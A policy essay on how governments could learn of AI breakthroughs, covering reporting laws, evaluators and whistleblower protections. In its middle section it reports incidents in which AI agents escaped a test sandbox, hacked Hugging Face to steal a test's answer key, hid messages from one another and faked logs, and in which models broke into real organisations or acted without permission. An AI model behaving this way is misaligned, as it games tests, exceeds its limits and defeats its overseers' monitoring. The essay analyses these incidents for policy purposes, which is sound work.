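A large AI company has more reason than a start-up to tell the government. Foreign spies already watch it and its rivals are close behind, so keeping quiet is less safe. It also has lawyers and contacts in several agencies, and it wants to sell to the government. It will usually report a breakthrough, though perhaps not everything about it. Anthropic told officials what Mythos Preview could do, but nothing public suggests that it explained how it had trained the model. If a breakthrough needed little computing power, officials would most need to know the method, because thousands of other groups could use it.

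A start-up like the one in the example has more to lose, because the discovery may be its only asset. Its investors would also have a say, and would probably advise keeping quiet at least until the next funding round.

Academics earn credit by publishing. Reporting a discovery privately to the government earns them little credit and might lead to a secrecy order like the one George Davida received in 1978. They therefore have a reason to post the paper first, since officials can hardly suppress a paper that thousands of people have already downloaded. If they do, their government learns of the discovery on the same day as all its rivals.

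For an anonymous individual, silence looks safest. Nobody is watching, so s is low, and a person without a lawyer or an employer may expect officials to take the discovery. A safe harbour helps little because the person would have to give a name to claim it. But somebody frightened of misuse could still send officials proof anonymously, such as solutions to problems that no known system can solve. Without proof, an unsigned email from someone claiming to have built superintelligence would be hard to distinguish from the many others like it.

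If a foreign state laboratory makes the discovery, its own government knows from the start. The laboratory would keep quiet to rival governments, because telling them would give away the lead for almost nothing in return, unless the state wanted to impress or deter a rival. Individual scientists may still decide to tell a rival government, as Pasechnik did.

### Bostrom on openness

The decision rule describes what suits the discoverer, while *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, considers what would be good for the world. Bostrom distinguished openness about source code, scientific results, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He expected more openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term, because more people can use the results.

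Bostrom worried about the period around the arrival of very advanced AI. A developer with a long lead can spend months on safety without falling behind. If everybody has the leader's code and methods, the race is tighter, and a developer that accepts a delay or a weaker system for the sake of safety may lose. But openness also makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of AI to itself. He thought that sharing safety techniques and goals was probably good on balance, but that sharing code, science and possibly capabilities could make the race more dangerous.

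A confidential report to one government avoids much of this danger, because rivals don't receive the method. But the government may start its own project, as Britain did after reading the MAUD report, and a leak would make the race closer just as publication would. Disclosing only a capability is also riskier when the method needs little computing power. Even after o1-preview, DeepSeek had a rival model online within about ten weeks. News that somebody had trained a superhuman system on ten chips would prompt thousands of groups to look for the method.

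### Discoverers who would not weigh any of this

One objection to the decision rule is that many discoverers would publish out of habit, and nobody can weigh the risks of a discovery before noticing that it is important. The Berkeley physicists published their plutonium result this way in 1940, as DeepSeek did with GRPO in 2024.

This objection is strong early in a discovery, when a researcher sees nothing to report and no reward or safe harbour would change that. The rule becomes useful once the system works and its owner realises what it is. By then the basic method may already be online, leaving the owner to decide only whether to reveal the last improvements and the fact that they worked.

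Habit can also keep people quiet. A company researcher who has signed a confidentiality agreement normally tells outsiders nothing, including government officials, and may never weigh reporting against staying silent.

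## Reporting laws tested on a small AI laboratory

A legal duty to report could override both habit and self-interest, and California, New York and the European Union have each passed laws that impose one. We can test how far these laws reach on a hypothetical firm with 15 employees and no revenue. The firm finds a new learning method and trains a model with 10²² FLOP, spending $8,500 to $25,000 on rented chips. It sees that the model does scientific research better than any other system it knows of, but it releases nothing and tells nobody.

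### California's SB 53

SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, follows the "trust but verify" approach of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that companies know the most about their own models, so they design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for officials to check.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which gives the text of the law, defines a "frontier developer" as someone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The firm's model is probably a foundation model, which the law defines as a general model that people can adapt to many tasks. But the firm used only a ten-thousandth of the required computing power, so it isn't a frontier developer. Building on somebody else's giant model probably wouldn't change this, because the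 definition covers only those who have used that much computing power themselves.

The heavier duties fall only on a "large frontier developer", meaning one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that most of the law's requirements apply only to developers that pass both tests.

Even if California dropped both tests, the firm would have nothing to report. A developer has to publish a report on a model only when it lets outsiders use it. It also has to report any "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

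- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk (one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage) leads to actual harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

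The developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If lives are in immediate danger, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But a model that is surprisingly good at research doesn't count as an incident, even if a government would want to know about it.

California's legislators wrote into the law that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". For now the law only encourages developers to report incidents with models below the threshold.

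### New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has the same compute threshold, revenue test and four kinds of incident. But developers must report to a new office in the state's financial regulator within only 72 hours of having good reason to believe an incident has happened. New York also exempts its universities' academic research on AI, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains. If the 15 people worked at Columbia, they would not have to report to the state, however much compute they used.

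The EU's AI Act comes much closer to classifying models by ability. Under *Article 51* (AI Act Service Desk), a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have them. A provider whose model qualifies must notify the European Commission within two weeks, whatever its revenue.

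The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* include the model's size, data, training compute, test results and number of users. The laboratory's model would qualify if judged only on ability.

The firm is still exempt because it has released nothing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* reproduces, excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. The Commission's guidelines, which Technology's Legal Edge (2025) describes as non-binding, also set a rough minimum of 10²³ FLOP for a general-purpose model, ten times what the firm used. An unusually capable model could count with less.

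If the firm started selling access in Europe, it would have to notify the Commission, but it would still have no duty to report in California. A firm that failed to notify the Commission might go unnoticed for a while. *Recital 113* of the Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, deals with designation and covers the case in which the Commission "becomes aware" of an unreported model, so an official or a scientist on the panel has to spot it first.

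The Act also requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents without undue delay. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025. Companies that sign it must file a first report within two days of a disruption of infrastructure, five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days of a death and 15 days of other serious harm.

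| | California | New York, from 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation below it |
| Revenue test | Over $500 million for most duties | Over $500 million for most duties | None |
| What counts as an incident | Actual harm, or dangerous deception by a model | The same | Serious harm, disruption or breach |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 2 to 15 days under the code |
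| The firm's duty before release | None | None | None |
| The firm's duty after release | None | None | Notify the Commission within two weeks |

### The same discovery at a large company

If OpenAI or Anthropic made the discovery instead, with the same small training run, the company could use the model in secret without having to report it to California. Both companies are large frontier developers, but the duties in the state laws concern a developer's frontier models, and a model trained with 10²² FLOP is not one.

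The company would probably not stay in that position for long. If it applied the method on a big cluster and passed 10²⁶ FLOP, the new model would count. An existing frontier model would also count if the company improved it with an extra stage of training that took little computing power, as DeepSeek did to turn V3 into R1, because both states add later training to the original run.

From then on, the most useful rule covers internal use. A large frontier developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its frontier models inside the company. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the company sets. New York has the same rule, except that its office must agree to the schedule. No other rule in either state regularly gives officials information about models that nobody outside the company has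 used.

A three-month wait would be acceptable, even within the two years that Byrnes allows. The summary's content is a bigger problem, because the company has to summarise risks and could write that a new model is better at designing viruses without mentioning that it learned this with a thousandth of the usual computing. If its assessors thought the risk was low, the summary might be a few reassuring lines.

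*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) adds that if a risk assessment can trigger a duty to report, companies have a reason to skip the assessment or do it badly, unless the law also sets minimum requirements for it.

The summary might also never reach Washington. California lets state officials share incident reports with the federal government, but its list of what they may share omits internal-use summaries, which only staff with a specific need to know may read. Few people at California's agency, which mostly handles fires and earthquakes, could tell an ordinary model improvement from a new kind of AI, and the state's rules would make it hard for them to ask a federal scientist. New York lets its office share both incident reports and internal-use summaries.

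In Europe, a company that planned to release the new model would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model had high-impact capabilities. A company that planned to keep the model for its own research could probably rely on the same exemption as the small firm.

### What companies reported in the summer of 2026

The incident rules had a real test in 2026, when AI models broke into outside companies' systems. On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced that an AI agent had hacked it. KQED reported that the attacker took more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the attacker was a combination of its own models, one of them unreleased.

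OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills in a sandbox, a computing environment with no internet access. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw, escaped, and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. According to Mission Local, about 700 agents joined the attack, and OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May.

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told California legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53, although it looks like exactly the kind of event a reporting law is for. In July, Arnold and Llerena had gone through the law's four categories and found it unclear whether the attack qualified. Three of them require harm far beyond a stolen answer key. The fourth requires both deception and a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The public did not yet know whether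 the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, and Arnold and Llerena thought the higher risk would be the hardest part to prove.

About two weeks after Snow's statement, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups that OpenAI had given access, reported evidence of deception. They said the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This shows a flaw in the rule, because officials needed this information to decide whether anyone had to report it.

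Anthropic searched its own records because of OpenAI's announcement. According to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. A mistake had left the test machines connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no access. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic contacted the victims on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. It told the public on 30 July, but the report doesn't mention notifying a government.

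| Incident | Who knew before the public | Public announcement | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models attack Hugging Face | Both companies | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) | None under SB 53, according to the state |
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations | Anthropic, its testing partner and two victims | 30 July | None under SB 53, according to Mission Local |
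| Claude Mythos 5 acts without permission in a British test | Britain's AI Security Institute | 4 August | None needed, since a government ran the test |

*A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) also lists incidents at Google and Meta. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the British case. Officials in that case did not need a reporting law because they were running the model themselves.

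A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident also doesn't apply to incidents the company hasn't noticed. Anthropic didn't notice its incidents for up to three months, even though it had complete transcripts.

*California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, arguing that the company's lack of safeguards led to the attack. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents, so the state may learn much more than any incident report would have contained. But the state could sue because the attack had a victim, whereas the invented firm has harmed nobody.

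State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. That bill might well have helped with OpenAI, but it applied only to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train, so the small firm would also have been far below its thresholds.

### Federal rules, repealed and proposed

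The federal government briefly had a reporting rule of its own. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of powerful models to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, their security and the results of their safety tests. The order defined these models partly by what they could do, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon. But until the department wrote a technical definition, the rule applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological data. Owners of computing clusters equivalent to at least about 100,000 H100 chips also had to report them.

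The invented firm would have been below all these limits, though a firm working on biology would have been only a factor of ten below its limit. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished its detailed rules.

Congress has not replaced it. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would override some state laws, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The draft would make developers publish a safety framework and report on their tests, but would not make them get government approval to release a model, the American Action Forum explains. Another House bill, introduced later that month, would require frontier developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*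 (2026). This would be closer to a duty to report a discovery, at least for companies that already count as frontier developers.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three stronger proposals that were pending by December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up testing of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

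- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent testing organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on independent testers, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them.

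The MONITOR Act would require a licence to release a model, so it would not affect a firm that releases nothing. The SAFE AI Act could let officials learn about unreleased models, but only if they knew that the firm existed.

The original FRONTIER Act, from July, set different requirements for developers of different sizes. One sponsor said it focused on "the handful of companies" building the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That focus is sensible if big models are the dangerous ones, but it leaves out whoever makes a breakthrough that needs little computing power.

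### Lower compute thresholds

The simplest remedy is to lower the threshold. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* objects that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months, so a fixed threshold will miss newer models that are just as powerful. At that rate, ordinary progress would take nearly 18 years to shrink a training run from 10²⁶ operations to 10²². At MIRI's rate for catching up, which cuts the computing needed by a factor of 16 to 60 each year, the same reduction would take between two and three and a half years.

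California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but the legislature has to pass them. This process might keep up with slow progress, but it would not help with a sudden jump.

A threshold of 10²² FLOP would cover the firm now. It would also cover thousands of small companies and universities, but a short form could keep their costs low. If, for illustration, 20,000 groups a year used that much computing power to train a model, and each spent ten hours on a report at $100 an hour, the total cost to them would be $20 million. Twelve full-time officials could spend an hour on each one, and if they wrongly flagged 1% of the reports, they would have about 200 groups to visit.

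The government would still have trouble learning of the breakthrough from reports. In the early months, an honest report would look like thousands of others. Once the model worked, the discoverer would have the strongest reason not to file, and officials could hardly tell whether a firm had failed to report a training run or had only done runs too small to report. A firm could also avoid reporting by keeping its runs just under 10²² FLOP.

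### Duties triggered by ability

The alternative is to make developers report what a model can do, regardless of the computing power behind it. Large companies sometimes do this already. In August 2026 OpenAI said that its upcoming model Astra had reached a critical level in the company's own safety rules, meaning it might carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some internal work on the model. A law could make such announcements compulsory and require companies to tell the government first.

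Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on whatever is most likely to change officials' understanding of the risks. Their list includes unexpected information, advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. The word "unexpected" would cover a breakthrough better than anything in the current laws. But it is vague, so a company's lawyers could say that the researchers had expected the result.

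The EU's phrase "high-impact capabilities" is hard for a small developer to apply, because it requires comparing a model with the most advanced ones, and by late 2026 those were probably unreleased models that no small firm could test. A regulator could avoid this by publishing a list of tests and scores. Any developer whose model beat the best published score by a set margin would have two weeks to report it. A small firm could check its model against the list in an afternoon.

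But the firm could also avoid the duty by not running the tests. The regulator could require every developer to run them, but it would again have to find every developer. The tests would miss a method at the toy stage, when a government would most want to know about it, and they might miss a model with unusual abilities that nobody had thought to test.

Penalties in the current laws are too small to change many firms' decisions. New York can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the start-up with a $100 million discovery and no legal protection, staying silent was worth $22 million more than reporting, so it would stay silent even if New York extended its fines to start-ups and caught every violation. If the chance of being caught were 10%, the fine would have to exceed $220 million to make reporting the better choice, far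 more than a firm without revenue could pay.

### Who may read the reports

Confidentiality makes companies more willing to be frank in their reports and keeps rivals from learning a method. SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from California's public records law, so outsiders will see only anonymous yearly totals of incidents. CalMatters (2025) lists the lack of full public visibility among the law's shortcomings.

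Secrecy also makes it harder for officials to understand what a laboratory has reported to them. Arnold and Llerena point out that outside experts, including employees of OpenAI's competitors, asked many of the best questions about the Hugging Face attack because they could read about it. A confidential summary of a new learning method might have only three readers, none of them specialists. Public disclosure would let specialists assess the method, but it would also reveal the method to every rival government.

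A collection of confidential reports would also be an excellent target for spies, since it would cover thousands of small groups. If lawmakers want detailed reports from small developers, they should pay for much better security than a state emergency agency normally needs. They could instead require firms to report only their results, and not their methods, until a federal scientist visits.

### Government evaluators inside companies

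An evaluator who works in the building avoids several of these problems. They can test an unreleased model directly, as Britain's institute did with Mythos 5, and don't have to wait for the company to decide whether something is an incident. They would also hear researchers talk, and might learn that a method matters more than a quarterly summary suggests.

How much an evaluator learns depends on the terms of access. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood Research to an 18-day period, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards or investigation had worked. For its own incidents, Anthropic agreed to give METR transcripts from outside the period in question and to let employees share confidential information, initially for eight weeks. The companies chose these terms, and government evaluators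 would need a law that set theirs.

The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within set limits. To enforce a limit, officials would have to measure those capabilities regularly, so they should notice a sudden jump even if nobody explained it. They might still miss the cause, because an evaluator who tests finished models could overlook a small experiment at the same company until somebody scaled it up.

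Companies have good reasons to dislike the arrangement. An evaluator who sees everything could be recruited by foreign spies or later join a competitor. A company that distrusted the White House might move its most sensitive work to a team the evaluators rarely met.

Resident evaluators are impractical for small groups. If the government had 200 of them and each visited one group a week for 50 weeks a year, visiting 20,000 groups once would take all of Byrnes's two years. The evaluators would also need a legal right to enter.

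For large companies, the main problem is delay. The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would not start until the middle of 2028.

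## Whistleblowers at AI companies, 2024 to 2026

Until government evaluators work inside AI companies, officials will depend heavily on what the companies' employees choose to tell them. An employee who helped make a breakthrough would know about it however little compute it took, and could explain why it matters. Since 2024, several people at AI companies have publicly warned about the technology or their employers, but hardly any have disclosed what an unreleased system could do or how it worked.

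### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing staff to promise never to criticise the company. According to the reporter's summary, quoted by Willison (2024), even admitting that the agreement existed would break it, and anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity (the stake in the company they had already earned), probably worth millions of dollars. Gizmodo reported that some people had only a week to decide. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million at risk (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

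Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. But his signature was reportedly on some of the papers that allowed the company to take equity back. Within a week of the Vox report, OpenAI had released most former staff from the ban on criticism and promised not to cancel vested equity, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

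In July insiders complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, that OpenAI's agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before taking concerns to regulators. The SEC forbids companies to obstruct people who want to report to it. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that OpenAI denied ever trying to stop staff from going to regulators, and published its whistleblowing policy in October. The policy has little detail on how the company would protect staff who report concerns, and reports go to the legal team, which would also have to defend OpenAI against them.

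On 4 June, between the Vox report and the SEC complaint, Kokotajlo and 12 others had published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind. All four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies themselves, and that ordinary whistleblower law was little help because many of the risks they feared were not illegal. They asked companies to promise four things:

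- no agreements that ban criticism about risks, and no punishment for such criticism through people's equity;
- an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- freedom to raise concerns with those bodies and the public, as long as trade secrets stay protected;
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

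The letter's third promise might not cover an employee who explained a new training method to a regulator, because the method is a trade secret. The letter leaves open whether telling an official in confidence would protect the secret well enough.

### What the warnings told governments

Neither the letter nor the SEC complaint contained a technical fact about AI. One of the signatories, William Saunders, provided one that September when he told a Senate subcommittee that for long periods he or hundreds of other OpenAI engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. His testimony was useful to a government worried about spies, but it didn't explain how the models worked.

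The best-known resignation of 2026 revealed little new information. Jacob Coxon announced on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He wrote that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, in a post that had more than 115 million views by the next day. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his equity vested, so he had no financial reason to promote the company. But he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety and was worried about what competition would make it do later. He also said that models now routinely recognise when someone is testing them, which developers had already disclosed in their reports.

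Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, replied that Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. An official could learn from this exchange that senior staff shared the fear, but it would not help the official work out whether anyone had found a new method.

David Robinson had better access to facts. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches. He resigned after three and a half years. In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he argued that OpenAI relied on trial and error, that this guaranteed failures, and that the failures were growing as the models improved. His example, the attack on Hugging Face, had been public since July.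 OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) mentions reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, though nobody has reported a link with Robinson's departure.

An official would have learned the most from the unnamed sources who told Axios in November 2026 about stronger models that Anthropic and OpenAI had not released.

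| Warning | Audience | New technical fact |
|---|---|---|
| Right to Warn letter, June 2024 | Public | None |
| Complaint about OpenAI's agreements, July 2024 | SEC | None |
| Saunders's testimony, September 2024 | Senate | Staff could have stolen models |
| Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | Public | None |
| Robinson's essay, October 2026 | Public | None known |
| Anonymous sources, November 2026 | Axios | Stronger unreleased models existed |

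People who resign in public have good reason to share only their judgements, because an opinion about risk is fairly safe to publish, whereas a test result or a training method probably belongs to the former employer. Some of these people may have told officials more in private. Officials can also learn from a public resignation whom to ask, and a former employee who has already spoken out may well agree to an interview. This works when the company is famous, but a researcher who left an unknown start-up with the same fears would probably get very little attention.

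### Whom the laws protect

Whistleblower laws mostly forbid employers to punish employees for certain kinds of report. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects only those employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments to the bill narrowed who qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). These employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or somebody inside the company with the power to act. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53 or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, in the same narrow sense as for incident reports. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting.

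California's older whistleblower law covers other employees too, but only when they report that somebody has broken the law. Most states have similar limits, though Sayidali and colleagues name New York as an exception.

The EU's 2019 Whistleblowing Directive protects far more people, including contractors, former staff and job applicants. They can report breaches of EU law inside the company or to the authorities, and can go public in some circumstances, for example if the authorities do not act. In November 2025 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the largest models, opened a secure online tool for reporting breaches of the AI Act. The directive's full protection for such reports was due to start in August 2026. An engineer in San Francisco could use the tool, but European law would do little to stop a Californian employer from firing them.

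Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who tell a regulator, the police or FBI, the attorney general, Congress or a manager about any of three things:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security;
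- a lapse in security that could let somebody steal AI at or beyond the state of the art.

An employee would need only a reasonable belief, and no contract could remove these rights. An employee who was punished could get their job back with double back pay. The bill was still waiting for a vote in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues described two other attempts. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with almost the same protections, which gave the protections their best chance of passing. A draft law called the Great American AI Act had its own version.

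| | SB 53 | EU rules | Proposed US act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Risk staff at frontier developers | Staff, contractors, applicants and others | Staff and contractors of any employer |
| What | Catastrophic danger, breach of SB 53 | Breach of EU law | Breach of federal law, neglected danger, poor security |
| To whom | Attorney general, federal authority, company | Company, authorities, sometimes the public | Agencies, Congress, company |
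| Status | In force | In force | Not passed by August 2026 |
| Legal, harmless breakthrough | Not protected | Not protected | Only through a security lapse |

### An employee with nothing illegal to report

Suppose a researcher at the 15-person firm wants to tell the government about its new learning method. The firm has broken no law, and its model has hurt nobody. SB 53 does not protect the researcher, because a firm that trains with 10²² FLOP is not a frontier developer. It would not protect the same researcher at OpenAI either, unless the job included managing risk. European law offers no protection while the model is unreleased, because the firm does not yet have any duties under the AI Act. If the firm sold access in Europe without notifying the Commission, the researcher would have a breach to report. Whistleblower protection mostly covers people who reveal that a company has neglected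 a duty, so it has much the same gaps as the reporting laws.

The proposed American act is more promising because it has no compute threshold and applies to employers of any size. The researcher could argue that a method that lets thousands of groups build superhuman AI is a danger to national security. But *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) says the bill would probably not protect reports of highly speculative future harms, and the firm's lawyers would call this one speculative. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) says the researcher might also have to prove both that the danger existed and that the firm had responded badly to it. No other federal whistleblower law has this second requirement, and the firm could point to almost any safety measure in its defence.

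The security provision might work better. A model that does science better than any other is clearly at or beyond the state of the art, and a 15-person firm probably couldn't stop a competent foreign spy from stealing it. The researcher could complain to a member of Congress that the system was on a poorly protected server, which would also reveal that the system existed. The senators who wrote the clause were presumably thinking of companies with famous models, but it is the only provision in any of these laws that would clearly help an employee in this position.

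### Whether staff know and trust the channels

No one has yet published results from a survey of AI company staff about whistleblowing. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders, is running one with Coventry University. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover awareness of concerns, barriers to speaking up and the channels people would use. Respondents do not have to name their employer, so AIWI plans to screen out impostors with trivia questions that only insiders could answer. Even encouraging results will need to be read cautiously, because people who distrust every reporting channel may not trust the survey enough to answer.

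In interviews, some insiders have said that they don't know their company's procedures and feel uncomfortable asking. Others expect subtle consequences rather than dismissal. At least four companies say in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) that they protect anyone who reports in good faith, even without being certain. But staff also judge these policies by what happens to colleagues. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and her former colleagues may not be able to either.

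The best figures on whistleblowers come from other industries. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers between 1978 and 2020. Employers or others retaliated against 57% to 67% of them, and about half suffered in their careers. At least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on their report. At least 87% seemed to have moral motives. At least two-thirds first reported the problem within a year of discovering it, which would be soon enough to matter even on Byrnes's timetable. But the sample includes only well-known people who came forward, so it provides little evidence about those who kept quiet.

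### How many people could tell

Whistleblowers can reveal what satellites and compute thresholds miss, and a law that protects them places almost no burden on companies unless they retaliate. Bullock and Arnold expect insiders to be a key source of information about AI whatever other powers the government acquires. That seems right for large companies, because many people there would know about an important discovery. The median organisation in Beri and Baker's cases had about 38,000 employees.

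A small team has far fewer potential informants. Suppose each person who knows of a discovery independently has a 2% chance of telling the government in any year. The chance that at least one of n people reports within t years is then 1 − 0.98ⁿᵗ. Over two years this comes to 98% if 100 people know, 45% for a firm of 15 and 18% for a team of five. The true figure for the team of five is probably lower, since its members may be friends who talk each other out of reporting. But small teams sometimes fall out badly. At least a third of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers seemed to hold a grudge, and a co-founder whom the others had pushed out would know everything about the discovery.

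Most insiders also complain internally first. AIWI found this in all six cases of named whistleblowers it studied at AI and other technology companies. An employee at Google can go to a manager or an ethics office, but someone in a team of five would have to tell the founder, who could then cut off their access to the company's systems.

Money is a smaller obstacle for an employee than for the company. The start-up in the earlier example would have needed a reward of more than $22 million. With the same 25-point rise in risk, an employee who owned 1% of its $100 million discovery would have an expected loss of $250,000, and might also lose a job and friends. Each of five equal partners would have an expected loss of $5 million. American whistleblower programmes pay sums of this size. By mid-2025 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, an average of about $5 million. But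 the SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalty their information leads to, and a lawful discovery brings no penalty. The government would have to offer a fixed reward from its own budget, which would attract reports from many people who wanted the money.

### Trade secrets

Even a well-paid informant could face a lawsuit. Since 2016 federal law has let people disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official, but only to report or help investigate a suspected violation of law. A researcher who described a legal training method to the FBI would not be protected, and would probably be breaking a confidentiality agreement too. Taking a copy of the model as proof would be riskier still, because to the company it would look like Linwei Ding's theft of trade secrets from Google.

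The researcher could lower the risk by describing what the system can do but not how it works. Officials would still know which firm to visit. Congress could go further and protect employees who confidentially tell a named government office about an AI system much more capable than the public knows, even if no one has broken a law. Companies would object that a resentful employee could give away their most valuable secret. Bullock and Arnold take that concern seriously, though mainly because secrets might reach competitors. Limiting reports to one secure office would reduce the danger but not remove it.

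### Who would read the report

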